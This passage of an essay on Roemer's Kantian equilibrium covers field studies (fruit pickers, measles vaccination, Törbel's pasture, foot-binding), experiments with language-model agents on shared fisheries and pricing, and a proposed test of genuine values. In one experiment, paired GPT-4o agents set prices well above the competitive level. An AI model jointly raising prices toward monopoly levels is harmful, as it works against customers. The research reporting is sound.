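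Roemer proves that these pairings are efficient in the whole economy, however much the fishers differ, as long as everyone puts in some effort. He also finds a continuous range of rules between sharing by effort and sharing equally, each of which is efficient under its own kind of Kantian reasoning. No rule outside that range can be made efficient in this way.

Fishing communities usually let people keep what they catch, and bands that hunted big game typically divided it equally. Roemer speculates that the communities that flourished may have learned the kind of Kantian reasoning that matched their sharing rule, perhaps after a clever priest worked it out. In the example, though, the wrong kind lowers the total by less than 3%, so a community that used it wouldn't fall far behind. Multiplicative reasoning also treats people as entitled to the advantage of a faster boat, and Roemer sees no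 obvious reason why fishing communities would accept that.

Roemer describes how people who already reason in the Kantian way can reach equilibrium. Each fisher works out the factor by which they would like to rescale everyone's effort, and applies it to their own. If Anna and Ben share the catch by effort and start from the Nash outcome, their efforts go from 2.07 and 3.72 to 1.58 and 3.18 in one round, and then approach 1.2 and 3.6. The Kantian equilibrium is an attractor here, as in what Roemer calls well-behaved cases, but only because both fishers reason in the Kantian way from the start.

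A study of a British fruit farm provides rare field evidence of behaviour moving toward a Kantian equilibrium. In the study, which Roemer describes, Oriana Bandiera and her colleagues observed about 40 pickers a day. The farm divided a fixed sum among them according to how much each picked, so anyone who worked faster reduced the others' pay. The pickers would all have been better off if everyone worked slowly, and they did slow down as they gained experience of the scheme, especially alongside experienced colleagues. Roemer thinks they had learned to reason in a Kantian way, although the researchers left open whether the motive was altruism or collusion backed by threats.

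In a 2005 article, Bandiera, Iwan Barankay and Imran Rasul reported that pickers limited their effort only where they could see one another. This is evidence against explaining their restraint by pure altruism, or by Kantian reasoning that doesn't depend on being watched. The farmer lost from the arrangement because the equilibrium was only among the pickers.

### Childhood vaccination

The main attempt to test Kantian equilibrium on public conduct concerns measles vaccination. Vaccinating one child also protects others, so a selfish parent might rely on other people's children being vaccinated. *Nash versus Kant* (De Donder, Llavador and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of adults aged 20 to 45 in Canada, France, Germany, Mexico, the United Kingdom and the United States, with 1,052 to 1,210 people in each country. Respondents said how likely and how bad they thought the vaccine's side effects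 were and how dangerous they thought measles was. Parents also said whether they had vaccinated their child, and the share who said they had ranged from 83% in the United States to 97% in Mexico.

The study compares a model in which every parent is a Nasher with one in which every parent is a multiplicative Kantian, who asks whether she would like everyone's probability of vaccinating to change by the same factor. It doesn't classify individual parents as one or the other. For each model, the researchers calculated how often parents would have to "tremble", or do the opposite of what the model implied, to account for the survey answers. They repeated the calculation on 1,200 random resamples of each country's data. The Kantian model required fewer trembles in all six countries, and the difference was significant at the 99.9% level.

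However, the Kantian model always predicts more vaccination than the Nash model, and most parents had vaccinated, so another motive that raised the predicted rates might have fit the data as well. De Donder and colleagues acknowledge that other models might fit better, including one with a mixture of Kantians and Nashers. They also cite earlier work by Eunha Shim and colleagues, who explained decisions about flu vaccination by a moderate degree of altruism.

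A further difficulty is that both models give parents a bonus for vaccinating, which represents the satisfaction of doing what doctors recommend and what most neighbours do. The bonus averages 0.003 on a scale where a child's death or severe disability counts as 0 and good health as 1. This is small, but it is much larger than the health benefit to the child. At the American vaccination rate, an unvaccinated child has about a 0.045% chance of catching measles before the age of five, and the typical respondent thought that 0.3% of cases end in death or severe disability. On these figures, vaccination spares the child a risk of about 1.4 in a million.

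Suppose a parent fears a 1% chance of a side effect that would take away 15% of the value of good health. She counts this as a loss of 0.0015, about a thousand times the benefit to her own child. Whether she is a Nasher or a Kantian, she vaccinates because the bonus she gets from following advice and fitting in is larger than that loss. Nashers and Kantians differ only when a parent's fears outweigh the bonus and the benefit to her own child combined. If the difference is 0.00005, a Nasher doesn't vaccinate, while a Kantian vaccinates with a probability of about 48%. Much of the vaccination in the Kantian model therefore comes from a wish to follow advice and fit in.

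De Donder and colleagues ran a second survey in the United States and France to ask about motives. They asked people to imagine that so many children had been vaccinated against an illness that it could no longer spread easily. A Nasher would then see less reason to vaccinate, but 68% of Americans and 57% of French respondents said this would encourage them to vaccinate, and only 6% and 7% said it would discourage them. When asked about learning that others had vaccinated their children, 61% of Americans and 46% of French respondents said it would encourage them.

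These answers count against Nash reasoning, but they aren't specifically Kantian. People may take other parents' decisions as a sign that the vaccine is safe, or just want to do what most people do. An earlier draft, *A game-theoretic analysis of childhood vaccination behavior* (2021), conjectures that a social norm of vaccinating evolved because free riding leaves everyone worse off, but the surveys can't test this. Mandates and vaccination in schools may also account for some of the differences between countries, as the later version acknowledges.

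### Seeing and being seen

Jon Elster's explanation of public cooperation doesn't require anyone to ask the Kantian question. He distinguishes social norms, which influence people when others can see what they do, from "quasi-moral" norms, which influence them when they can see what others do. A typical quasi-moral norm is to do one's share if most other people are doing theirs. His main historical example is the American colonists' boycott of British goods before the Revolution. Local committees watched for violations and published offenders' names, so colonists could see others taking part and knew that others could see them.

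Roemer's everyday examples fit Elster's account about as well as Roemer's own, because others can often see whether people cooperate. Neighbours can see who puts out their recycling. Votes are secret, but others can often tell who went to the polls. At a picket line, everybody can see who has joined the strike and who has gone in to work.

Voting and strikes also raise the question of who counts as a participant. If 10% of each party's voters stayed at home, the result would usually be the same and those voters would save a journey. A voter who asks what she would like the whole electorate to do may therefore have little reason to want a high turnout, though she would want one from her own side. Similarly, workers may all want one another to stay on strike, but their employer doesn't.

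Roemer's other example is wartime Britain, where people spoke of "doing one's bit". His evidence is mostly *Foyle's War*, a television detective series. He attributes people's cooperation to solidarity and trust, but Britain also had conscription, rationing and prosecutions for black-market trading. He adds that many people think this culture of cooperation has largely faded. If so, it depended on the wartime emergency.

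In Roemer's account, Kantian reasoning depends on trust, so he describes many people as "conditional Kantians". They are hard to distinguish from people who follow a quasi-moral norm, since both cooperate more when others do. Recycling illustrates what one would have to vary to tell the two apart.

| What changes | Conditional Kantian | Follower of a quasi-moral norm | Follower of a social norm |
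|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours can no longer see her bin | Still recycles | Still recycles | Recycles less |
| She can no longer see their bins, but trusts that they recycle | Still recycles | Recycles less | Still recycles |
| Everyone still recycles, but she learns that it no longer does any good | Stops | Still recycles | Still recycles |

Altruists would stop in the last case too. To distinguish them from Kantians, a researcher would need a situation in which one household's recycling does no good but everyone's does, for example because the plant can process the waste only if most of the town sorts it.

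In a field experiment, Alan Gerber, Donald Green and Christopher Larimer tested whether people are more likely to vote when their neighbours will know whether they did. They sent letters to some registered voters before a 2006 primary election in Michigan. Turnout was 29.7% among people who got no letter and 31.5% among those whose letter appealed to civic duty. It rose to 37.8% when the letter listed the neighbours' voting records and promised an updated list after the election. The prospect of being seen by neighbours therefore had a much larger effect than an appeal to duty, although nearly a third of people voted without any letter.

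In a hotel experiment published in 2008, Noah Goldstein, Robert Cialdini and Vladas Griskevicius found that 35% of guests reused their towels when a card mentioned the environment, and 44% did when it said that most guests reused theirs. Guests couldn't see one another's choices, so the increase looks like the effect of a quasi-moral norm. But a conditional Kantian would respond the same way, because the card also gives her a reason to trust the others. The experiment didn't vary what would happen if everyone acted alike, so it can't distinguish Kantian reasoning from Elster's norms.

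### A pasture with fines

Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed shared resources for a long time. One of her cases in *Governing the Commons* (1990), based on the anthropologist Robert Netting's research, is the Swiss village of Törbel, where households graze their cows on a shared mountain pasture in summer. Since 1517, a rule has forbidden them to send up more cows than they can feed over the winter.

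A Kantian could support a rule that limits how many cows a household may graze according to how much hay it has. An extra cow benefits its owner, but if every household sent extra cows, they would ruin the pasture. The rule also resembles sharing a lake's catch in proportion to effort. A household with little hay might prefer the same number of cows for everyone, so the grazing may be a Kantian equilibrium even if some households dislike the rule.

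Törbel let a local official fine people who exceeded the limit and keep half of each fine, rather than relying on conscience. The official therefore profited from punishing cheats, whereas Roemer's argument that selfish people won't punish them assumes that doing so leaves the punisher worse off. The villagers still had to keep the official honest, but that takes much less effort than having everyone watch everyone else.

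If the fines alone kept people within the limit, the expected fine would have to exceed the gain from cheating. Suppose an extra cow is worth 10 to a household, the official catches 30% of offenders, and the fine is 12. The expected fine is only 3.6, so a selfish household would send the extra cow to graze. Ostrom noted that fines in long-lasting commons were often small compared with what people could gain by breaking the rules. Roemer describes a similarly mild system among lobster fishers in Maine. Someone who puts out too much gear first finds messages on his buoys, then gets a visit from a committee, and has his gear destroyed only after a third offence.

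Ostrom concluded that people keep such rules when they are confident that most others do, and that monitoring both deters cheats and gives people this confidence. This is close to Roemer's conditional Kantians and Elster's quasi-moral norms. But even a small fine can hurt a household if it damages its reputation in a village where people depend on one another. A more decisive test would be to see whether the number of cows changed if the official stopped counting them and nobody could tell who owned which cows.

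### A custom that lasted for centuries

A rule can also last for centuries even if people wouldn't want everyone to follow it. For most of a thousand years, many Chinese families bound their daughters' feet, which caused severe pain and often left the girls disabled for life. The political scientist Gerry Mackie argued in a 1996 article that families kept doing this because they believed a girl with natural feet wouldn't find a good husband. No family could safely stop alone, even if they would all have preferred that everyone stopped. On this account, the custom was a Nash equilibrium but not a Kantian one, like hunting hare in the stag hunt.

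Foot-binding ended quickly. In a rural county south of Beijing, nearly all women born before 1890 had bound feet, but families had stopped binding girls' feet by about 1920. Mackie attributes much of this change to associations whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The pledges allowed families to change together, so each could do what it would have liked every family to do. On this account, the old equilibrium lasted for centuries because families had no way to coordinate on leaving it.

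In *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017), Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates argued instead that foot-binding kept young girls sitting at work such as spinning, and that it declined when factory-made cloth reduced the value of what the girls produced. If they are right, parents had an economic reason to continue a practice that harmed their daughters, and stopped when that reason disappeared.

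## Experiments on language models: whether artificial agents reach Kantian outcomes

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can play the same games as people, and researchers can start them from any norm and run them repeatedly. If these agents cooperate, they may have been told to universalize, or they may be imitating the human writing they learned from, which contains plenty of advice about fairness and overfishing. They may also have started out behaving differently and come to cooperate by dealing with one another. Only this last explanation would support the idea that Kantian equilibria attract norms.

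Samoylenko's *Kantian Equilibrium in the Age of Multi-Agent Systems*, a contribution to the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested whether introducing Kantian agents improved strategies and payoffs in a game. The agents in the game share a limited supply of computing power and can easily overuse it. Samoylenko prompted some agents to maximize their own payoffs and others to consider what would happen if everyone relevant followed the same rule. The models could reproduce Kantian reasoning, but weaker models sometimes seemed to do better than stronger ones. The results also depended on how the prompt specified the Kantian agent, which could matter here because "the same cut for everyone" might mean a cut in jobs or in processor time.

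### Training a model to be Homo moralis

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) changed the model itself. They began with the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o and had it play the games that van Leeuwen and Alger had used with people. In the sequential prisoner's dilemmas, GPT-4o cooperated 97% of the time as first mover and 98% of the time in reply to cooperation, compared with 30% and 31% for the human participants.

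GPT-4o's cooperation looks very Kantian, but it cooperated about as often whatever the payoffs were. When Lu and colleagues fitted van Leeuwen and Alger's statistical model to its choices, κ was 0.05, half the human figure. In the fitted model, a dislike of earning more than one's partner accounted for most of the cooperation. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, which work through a problem before answering, almost never cooperated. So the models that reasoned more were further from the Kantian outcome, although they also differed from GPT-4o in other ways.

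Describing the agent in the prompt as selfish or as Kantian did little to make GPT-4o behave that way. It cooperated a great deal under both descriptions, and didn't respond to payoffs as either kind of agent would. Lu and colleagues therefore trained two versions of it, each on 400 worked examples of the sequential prisoner's dilemma. One set gave the choices of a selfish player and the other those of Homo moralis with κ = 0.5, and both included the calculations behind the choices. The researchers picked most of the examples so that altruism or a dislike of inequality would have led to a different choice.

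The moral version did respond to payoffs. In one game, mutual cooperation pays each player 45, mutual defection pays each 15, a lone defector gets 90 and a lone cooperator gets 10. Each player is equally likely to move first or second, so if everyone cooperates when moving first and defects when moving second, they average 50, which is more than the 45 from mutual cooperation. In this game the model returned its partner's cooperation only 32% of the time. It always did so in a similar game where mutual cooperation pays 55.

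A pure Kantian would behave that way, but the formula behind the training examples implies otherwise. In the second game, the model predicted that 90% of its partners would cooperate when they moved first. A player with this belief gains 15.75 on average by defecting in reply, and would lose only 5 if everyone did the same. With κ at 0.5, the formula weights these two amounts equally, so the player should defect.

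The new preferences also carried over poorly to other games. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes a division and the other accepts or refuses. Suppose the proposal gives the second player 15 out of 100, and refusing leaves both players with 10. Homo moralis accepts, because refusing leaves her with 5 less and would bring her no benefit even if everyone refused. The moral version accepted this offer 2% of the time, and the selfish version never did.

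Lu and colleagues also asked about self-driving cars that must sacrifice either their passengers or a larger number of pedestrians. When the choice was between one passenger and ten pedestrians, all three versions of GPT-4o, including the untrained one, always judged it moral to sacrifice the passenger. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to buy a car that saves the most lives. The selfish version's rating fell from 87.5 when the other passenger was a coworker to 20 when it was a family member. The moral version's rating barely changed, from 67 to 66. But the untrained version's rating fell only from 71 to 66, so most of this consistency existed before the training.

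In the last test, two copies of the same version set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. The Nash price is 1.47, and the simple Kantian equilibrium between the two firms is the monopoly price, 1.93. The table gives average prices over the last 20 rounds of three runs.

| Version of GPT-4o | Prompt stressing long-run profit | Prompt encouraging price cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.84 | 1.53 |
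| Selfish | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Moral | 1.64 | 1.44 |

Lu and colleagues regard the moral version's low prices as consistent with a preference for outcomes that could be universalized. This makes sense if customers' interests count. But the training formula includes only the players' own payoffs, and for κ = 0.5 it implies a single-round price of about 1.71, well above Nash. The model may instead have associated the training examples with what it had already learned about acting morally, which would include not overcharging people. The wording of the prompt mattered about as much as the training. Switching prompts changed the moral version's price by 0.20, and training lowered the price by the same amount under the long-run profit prompt.

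### Five agents and a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, the simulation used in the best-known experiments on cooperation among language models. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Every month they privately decide how much to catch, then see one another's catches and talk. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, but if less than 5 tons are left, the fishing ends. If the lake starts full, each agent can take 10 tons a month indefinitely, or 120 tons over the simulation's 12 months.

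Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models with instructions that favoured neither greed nor cooperation. Most ran out of fish within a month or two, and did no better in two equivalent scenarios about grazing and pollution. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for the full year in 53% of runs across the three scenarios.

The researchers then added a universalizing prompt, which told the agents that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated this test on the lake with a few runs per setting and included some newer models.

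| Model | Months the lake lasted without the prompt | Months with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 1 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 6.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 12 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 12 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 12 |

Agents can keep the lake stocked with fish without reaching a Kantian equilibrium. Without the prompt, the GPT-4o agents caught only 71 tons each over the year, so each would have done better if all had caught more. With the prompt, they caught 116 tons each. The GPT-4-turbo and DeepSeek-V3 agents caught about 120 tons each with or without it.

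The prompt also spared the agents a calculation, because it gave them the number as well as the moral idea. Silverio et al. (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, tested the two separately and concluded that the improvement came mainly from the number. Prompts with explicit numerical guidance consistently outperformed abstract ethical ones. The weaker models may therefore have overfished because they couldn't predict the consequences, not because they had never considered what everyone should do. Silverio et al. also found that a much smaller recent model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, could sustain the resource. Only the largest models had managed this in 2024, so such results can go out of date quickly.

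Another of Curvo and colleagues' experiments points to imitation. They replaced the lake with a shared house where trash piles up and the agents have to remove it. The mathematics is the same, but most of the models that had emptied the lake, including GPT-4o-mini and both versions of Llama-3, kept the house habitable for all 12 months. The agents sometimes discussed taking turns, which never came up when they were fishing. Curvo and colleagues suggest that the models had learned how people share household chores. If the payoffs were really equivalent, the models must have been responding to the story, which has no effect on a Kantian equilibrium.

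### Agents that influence one another

Curvo and colleagues come closer to testing interaction by mixing different models in one group. GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month when it fished only with copies of itself. When one GPT-4o-mini agent fished with four DeepSeek-V3 agents, it overfished at first but cut back after they talked, and the lake lasted the year. In one conversation, a DeepSeek-V3 agent warned that the lake would be depleted if everyone increased their catch, and proposed a limit of 10 tons each. The GPT-4o-mini agent, which had taken 20, agreed to keep to the limit if everyone else did.

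An agent raised a version of the Kantian question unprompted, and this changed what another agent did. But this happened only where enough agents were already restrained. With two GPT-4o-mini agents and three DeepSeek-V3 agents, the lake survived in one run out of three. With three GPT-4o-mini agents and two DeepSeek-V3 agents, it collapsed in the first month, before talking could help. The restrained agents already had their norm when the runs began, so these runs show a norm spreading but not how it arose.

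Piatti and colleagues tested whether a cooperative norm could survive the arrival of a selfish newcomer. Four GPT-4o agents had three months to establish sustainable habits. A fifth then joined, told to maximize its own profit and knowing nothing of what had happened before. In some runs the others persuaded it to take less, and the group returned to its earlier pattern. But across all runs, the share in which the resource lasted the year fell from 53% to 33%, and the average catch fell from 66 tons to 35. So even with only one selfish agent, the cooperative norm was an attractor only some of the time.

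Over longer periods, how much agents cooperate depends heavily on the model. Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, used a game in which whatever one agent gives away is worth twice as much to the recipient, so everyone is better off when all give everything they have than when all give less. After each generation, the most successful agents survived and newcomers could learn from their strategies. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more generous over the generations and ended up much better off than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o agents. Results also varied between runs of the same model. The game alone therefore did not determine where a group ended up.

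Interaction can produce a shared norm without any moral prompt. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli repeatedly paired agents that earned a reward for choosing the same name. Whole populations settled on one name, although no agent could see what the population was doing. But every name was equally good if everyone used it, so each possible convention was a Kantian equilibrium. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether agents would leave a worse norm for a better one.

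### Learning by trial and error

Language models usually aren't trained further during these games, though they are given a record of earlier rounds. Simpler programs can learn the game from scratch, with no human text to imitate. *Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) used such programs in a version of the GovSim lake. Its ordinary learners estimate the reward for each action from experience and treat the other agents as part of the environment. Five of them learned to request about 48 tons each from a full lake, which emptied it in the first month. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, they learned always to defect.

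Bharadwaj and colleagues then changed the programs to update their estimates only after rounds in which every agent happened to choose the same action. These Kant-Q agents therefore learn what would happen if everyone did the same thing. The researchers prove that in symmetric games the agents' estimates all converge on the same values, and that acting on those values is a simple Kantian equilibrium. In the fishery, groups of 5 and of 200 agents learned to take 10 tons each from a full lake, and every agent caught 120 tons over the year.

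This worked only if the agents experimented together, using a shared random sequence to choose the same action at the same time. When five agents experimented separately, the chance that they would all try a particular catch that none currently favoured was about one in a million each time. With separate experimentation, the lake lasted 5.4 months with 5 agents and 1 month with 200. Kant-Q agents also have no defence against a program that always defects, since they neither detect nor punish it.

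These agents tend toward the Kantian equilibrium because their designers built the Kantian comparison into how they learn, as Roemer did with his imaginary fishers. Ordinary learners facing the same payoffs moved away from it.

### How to isolate interaction

An experiment could separate the effects of interaction from those of instruction and imitation by using a game whose Kantian answer is unfamiliar. The unequal garden would work if the researchers replaced gardening with an invented activity. Self-interest leads to contributions of 0.5 and 4.5, while the multiplicative test leads to 2 and 6. Neither pair is a round, equal share that models could easily copy from human writing.

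The researchers would first ask fresh copies of each model, which know only the rules, what they would contribute. If a model answered 2 and 6 at this stage, later cooperation wouldn't show that interaction had produced those contributions. The researchers would then start some groups with a history of contributing 0.5 and 4.5, others with 1 and 9, and others with equal amounts. The groups would play and talk for hundreds of rounds without any moral instruction. Some groups should contain different models, because copies of one model tend to choose alike, which makes cooperation easier than it would be among strangers.

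Once a group had settled, selfish agents would join it, a few at a time. If groups with different histories all ended up near 2 and 6, and returned there after the newcomers arrived, that would be strong evidence of an attractor for those models. If they all settled at about 1.63 and 6.48 instead, they would have reached Grillo's equal-gain outcome, perhaps because of how they talked about contributions. If each group kept its starting norm, the history the researchers gave it would explain its conduct better than any pull toward a Kantian equilibrium.

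## Can the test pick out genuine values?

Even if every group in such an experiment settled on contributions of 2 and 6, we wouldn't know whether its members valued anything. The boldest part of the claim about drift is that whatever is lost during the drift was not a genuine value. To check that, we need a test that a person could apply to one consideration at a time, such as honesty or wealth.

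The obvious test has two conditions. A consideration is a genuine value for someone if:

1. they would still hold it after reflecting, which here means learning the relevant facts, noticing conflicts among their views and revising them; and
2. judging by the views they then have, they would want everyone to hold it, and wouldn't rather have everyone switch to something else.

The second condition compares only worlds in which everyone holds the same norm or value, so it excludes the world a cheat would like, in which he lies and other people are honest.

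Neither Roemer nor Velleman proposed this test. The second condition has the form of Roemer's question, but he asks it about actions and takes each player's goals as given. *Kantian optimization* (Roemer 2015) allows for a social ethos, but as part of people's preferences. People use their ethos to answer the Kantian question, but never use the question to test the ethos itself.

Velleman's idea that values stay beneficial across many standpoints is close to the first condition but not the same, because a person can reflect for years without leaving her own standpoint. That condition draws more on Rawls's reflective equilibrium.

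### Seven cases

We need a standard other than the test to judge whether it gets a case right. In the table, something counts as a genuine value if the person honours it for its own sake.

| Consideration | Still held after reflection? | Wanted from everyone? | Result | Is the result right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Yes, perhaps with exceptions | Yes | Passes | Yes, unless the person is honest only because it pays |
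| Acquiring wealth | Yes, as a means | Yes if one person's wealth helps others, no if it is a contest | Varies | A pass is false |
| Cooperation professed to win trust | Yes, while it pays | No | Fails | Yes, but only if the person admits the motive |
| A political slogan | Often | Yes for a campaigner, no for someone who wears it as a badge | Varies | A pass may be false |
| A caste or honour norm that even its victims endorse | Yes, if they have grown used to it | Yes | Passes | No |
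| Devotion to one's own child | Yes | Depends on the wording | Varies | A failure is false |
| An artist's personal ideal | Yes | No | Fails | No |

The test depends on which values people hold, not on why they hold them. This matters even for honesty, which seems like an easy case. Suppose a shopkeeper gives correct change only because customers come back. On reflection, he still finds that honesty is profitable, and he would like everyone to be honest because he doesn't want his suppliers to cheat him. His honesty passes the test as easily as that of someone who would return a lost wallet at a loss.

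Whether the pursuit of wealth passes the test doesn't depend on wealth being a means to other things. Suppose Anna and Ben each put some effort into getting rich, at a cost equal to the square of that effort. If their businesses serve each other, so that each also gains from the other's effort, their situation is the same as in the garden example, and each would like both to contribute 1. If they care only about being richer than the other, Anna gets x1 − x2 − x1², where x1 is her effort and x2 is Ben's. When they make equal efforts, the first two terms cancel, so each would like both to make no effort. The pursuit of wealth therefore passes in a trading town and fails in a status contest, although people in both places want money as a means to something else.

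An extra question sorts this case correctly: would Anna still want wealth if it couldn't get her anything? Most people would say she wouldn't. But that question comes directly from the definition of a value, not from universalization.

The test does better when someone merely professes to value cooperation. A builder tells clients he believes in working together, because clients trust people who say so. If every builder said it for that reason, nobody would believe it, and he would prefer a world in which builders really did cooperate. His policy fails the test for the same reason as Kant's lying promise. But an interviewer hears only "I believe in working together", not his reason for saying it, and that statement passes.

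Someone who uses "Family Values" as a badge doesn't want the other party to adopt the slogan, because it would no longer show which side she is on, so the slogan fails the test for her. A campaigner wants the whole country to adopt it, so it passes for her, even if she has never considered what it would require of anyone.

In some households in northern India, the daughter-in-law eats last, after the men and the older women. A woman who has lived this way for thirty years may sincerely think it right and want every household, including her son's, to do the same. In that case both of the test's conditions hold, and her hunger counts against the custom only if she minds it.

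Devotion to a child raises the problem of wording that Kant's test faced. Ben doesn't want everyone to be devoted to his daughter, but he does want all parents to be devoted to their own children. Even the second wording can fail the test. Suppose Anna and Ben can each give their own child a benefit worth 1 or give the other's child a benefit worth 2. Whatever Ben does, Anna's child gets 1 more if Anna helps her own child. Yet each child gets 1 if both parents help their own, and 2 if both help the other's. Derek Parfit used cases like this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) to argue that ordinary loyalties can be self-defeating. Each parent, thinking only of their own child, would want both parents to be less partial. That is a good reason for the parents to agree to help each other's children, but it doesn't show that Anna's devotion isn't genuine.

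An artist's ideal is the clearest example of a genuine value that fails the test. A painter who has given up a comfortable career to paint nothing but grey seascapes would hate a world in which every painter did the same. "Pursue your own vision" would pass, like the monk's "follow your vocation", but it leaves out the particular things she cares about. The philosopher Philip Kitcher, in *Progressive Valuation*, a draft book chapter, distinguishes moral, ethical and personal values and discusses progress in aesthetic valuation separately. If he is right to keep them apart, wanting everyone to hold a value might be a reasonable test of whether it is moral, but it is a poor test of whether it is genuine.

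### Preferences taken as given

The daughter-in-law's case is the most damaging because it doesn't depend on wording or on anyone hiding a motive. A Kantian equilibrium depends on what people prefer, so if something has distorted their preferences, the equilibrium will have the same distortion. Roemer's theory doesn't explain how people came to have those preferences.

This can happen in the garden example. Suppose Anna and Ben are equally strong, have both contributed 0.5 for years, and have got used to a scruffy garden. They now care about it half as much, so Anna's payoff is 0.5(x1 + x2) − x1², and Ben's has changed in the same way. Each used to want both of them to contribute 1, but now each wants both to contribute 0.5. Their unchanged contributions have therefore become a simple Kantian equilibrium, even though, by their former tastes, each would gain 0.25 if both contributed 1.

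Philosophers call these adaptive preferences. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Amartya Sen has often cited a survey from 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which nearly half of the widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, but only about 2.5% of the widows did. Widows were among the most deprived people in the region. If somebody had asked them how households in general should share food, their answers might have reflected how little they had learned to expect.

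Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, point to feminist and critical race scholarship that refuses to take preferences at face value where there is structural inequality. According to this work, power relations shape what people want from work and care, and how far they think they should obey or speak up for themselves. Someone deciding whether everyone should keep a caste norm would rely partly on these preferences.

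But a person who goes along with an oppressive norm may not have adapted to it. The philosopher Serene Khader has warned against assuming that such people lack values of their own. A wife may eat last because it keeps the peace and protects her children's prospects, while knowing exactly what she loses by it. Her endorsement is then strategic, and she might say so to someone she trusted.

### When a number replaces a value

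Preferences can also change because an institution offers people something easier to want. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this value capture. A person whose values are rich and subtle, or becoming so, enters a setting that presents a simplified version of those values, usually as a number, and they come to reason from the simplified version instead. For example, someone may take up running because she enjoys it and wants to be healthy, buy a watch that counts her steps, and end up walking just to reach 10,000. Grades, university rankings and counts of online "likes" can have similar effects.

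The runner's step count could easily pass the test. On reflection, she might realise that it isn't a genuine value, but she could easily defend it because walking is good for her. She also has good reason to want other people to adopt the same target, because then they can compare scores. Her original enjoyment of running is harder to describe and differs from other people's, so she is less likely to want everyone to share it.

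This complicates the claim about drift, because convergence alone doesn't show that people have learned what matters. When they converge on considerations that are easy to state and share, they may instead have all adopted the same simplified measure of it.

Organizations can lose track of values in a similar way. In an example from Edelman and colleagues, a user wants meaningful connection, which a social media platform records as daily active users, advertisers as ad impressions, and markets as quarterly revenue. Each number is useful to the people who rely on it, but none measures whether the user found meaningful connection.

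### Information, other standpoints and a way out

A defender of the test could answer that these people haven't reflected under the right conditions, in some cases because they lack information. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes severely malnourished women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh who hadn't considered themselves malnourished or their water unhealthy. After discussing these things in a government programme, they began to demand clean water, electricity and visits from a health worker. Their earlier acceptance would have failed the first condition, since it ended once they learned the facts.

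The runner, however, already knows all the facts about her steps. A separate objection, from Edelman and colleagues, is that people's preferences don't determine what counts as full information. Nobody could learn every fact, and we already need some idea of what matters to pick out the relevant ones.

Another reply is to have people consider a norm from other standpoints, as Velleman's idea about values suggests. This should help against a norm that looks good only to those at the top. It helps much less if everyone in the village has adapted to the custom, because asking more villagers would produce the same answer. People who have lived under two arrangements are better placed to compare them. But those who left the village may have left because they hated the custom more than most, so they aren't a fair sample either.

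One could also count only the opinions of people who are free of domination. The philosopher Bernard Williams suggested a principle of this kind, that people's acceptance of a justification for power doesn't count if that power produced the acceptance. This seems to disqualify caste. But on its own it might disqualify honesty too, since parents use their power to teach it and find honest children convenient. A better question is whether people would keep a belief once they understood how they came to hold it. Most adults still value honesty after learning why their parents praised it.

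It is easier to see whether people can leave than whether power has shaped their beliefs. The Amish baptize people as adults, often after they have seen something of life outside, and about 85% of young people join the church. This suggests that they value the Amish way of life, but most of them left school after the eighth grade, and leaving the community can mean losing a family and a livelihood. Applying the test therefore requires deciding how easy it must be to leave before staying counts as endorsement.

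These replies improve the test by adding judgments about what people need in order to judge well. Sorting genuine values from others then depends mostly on those judgments rather than on the Kantian question. The added judgments needn't amount to a complete morality, since people who disagree about caste may still agree that hunger, ignorance and fear are bad conditions for forming an opinion.

### Recording why people care

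Genuine values are hard to pick out partly because a preference doesn't include the reason for it. A ranking can record that someone puts her health above her work, but not that she does so to be around for her children. Written statements have a different weakness, since one like "be helpful" can mean almost anything.

Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value" to replace both. These are structured descriptions that limit what counts as a value without deciding which values people should have, much as grammar limits what counts as a sentence. A model might exclude anything that is only a means, or require that a value come from dealing with real moral situations, hold up across standpoints, or demonstrably improve on an earlier one. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical.

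*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) puts one such model into practice with a method called Moral Graph Elicitation. It adopts the philosopher Charles Taylor's view that values are the criteria, other than merely instrumental ones, that people use to make choices. Someone choosing a restaurant where she can reconnect with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion expresses something she cares about for its own sake.

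The method therefore involves asking people what they pay attention to when they choose. A value is a set of such criteria that a person often uses together and regards as part of living well. Two people who both say they value honesty can have different values. One may pay attention to how strong the evidence is for what she is saying, and the other to whether speaking feels true to herself.

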